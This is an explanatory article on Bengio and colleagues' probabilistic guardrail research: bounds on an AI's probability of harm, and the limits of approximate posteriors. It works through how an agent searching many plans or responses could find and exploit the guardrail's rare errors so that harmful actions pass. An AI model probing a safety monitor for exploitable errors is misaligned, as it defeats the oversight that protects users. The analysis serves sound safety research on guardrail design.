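If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory remains in the set of kept theories at all times. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any kept theory assigns to an action is at least the true probability. This guarantee is uniform, meaning that it holds for all actions simultaneously, so it also covers actions that an agent found by a long search.

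However, the proof assumes the exact posterior. In their toy experiment, Bengio and colleagues could compute it exactly because there were only 1,024 possible reward vectors. They warn that approximating the set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its posterior probability may fall to 0.0005. A sample would then need about 6,000 independent posterior draws to have a 95 percent chance of including it. If the prior probability is 2⁻³⁰, as it might be for a theory that takes 30 bits to describe, the number rises to 64 billion.

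Leaving out a theory can only lower the highest probability of harm, so an incomplete search makes actions look safer than they should. Bengio and colleagues propose amortized inference as one way to find cautious theories quickly, but leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They worry that an agent could learn to propose harmful actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. In a summary of the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computation can bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, so safety could improve as computing power grows.

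*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), from the same research program, gives more detail about the kind of convergence it needs. It describes a neural network trained to approximate posterior probabilities without pursuing goals, and assumes that the share of deployment queries with an error above a shrinking tolerance goes to zero as training continues. The paper acknowledges that the network may still be overconfident on some rare queries after any finite amount of training.

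This assumption is weaker than uniform accuracy. If one query in a million has a large error, someone who asks a single typical question will almost certainly get a good answer. But an agent that tries a million plans, each with the same chance of a large error, has a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one. If the error makes a harmful plan look safe and valuable, the agent will tend to choose it. The assumption does cover the queries that arise in deployment, but when an agent searches for errors, that means assuming its search won't find a large one.

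The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a network whose errors combine to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why this should be rare. Suppose serious harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges safety on 10,000 conversation turns. If one percent of networks make each error and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

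A search outside the network could find and combine errors that are not coordinated within it. Suppose a harmful agent can test 2,000 harmful responses on each turn, and the guardrail wrongly passes each one with an independent probability of one percent. The probability that the agent finds at least one response that passes on every one of the 10,000 turns is then more than 99.99 percent. This does not contradict the theorem, because the paper explicitly excludes adversarial queries, the safety of agents built around the network, and harm from uncoordinated mistakes.

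Bengio and colleagues recommend using safety margins to allow for approximation error, and giving no answer when the error may be large. If the network's estimate is within 0.005 of the posterior probability, a guardrail that must keep the probability of harm below 0.01 can accept only estimates below 0.005. The margin must cover the error on the actions the agent proposes. An error rate measured on ordinary queries may greatly understate the error on actions that an agent selected because the guardrail accepted them.
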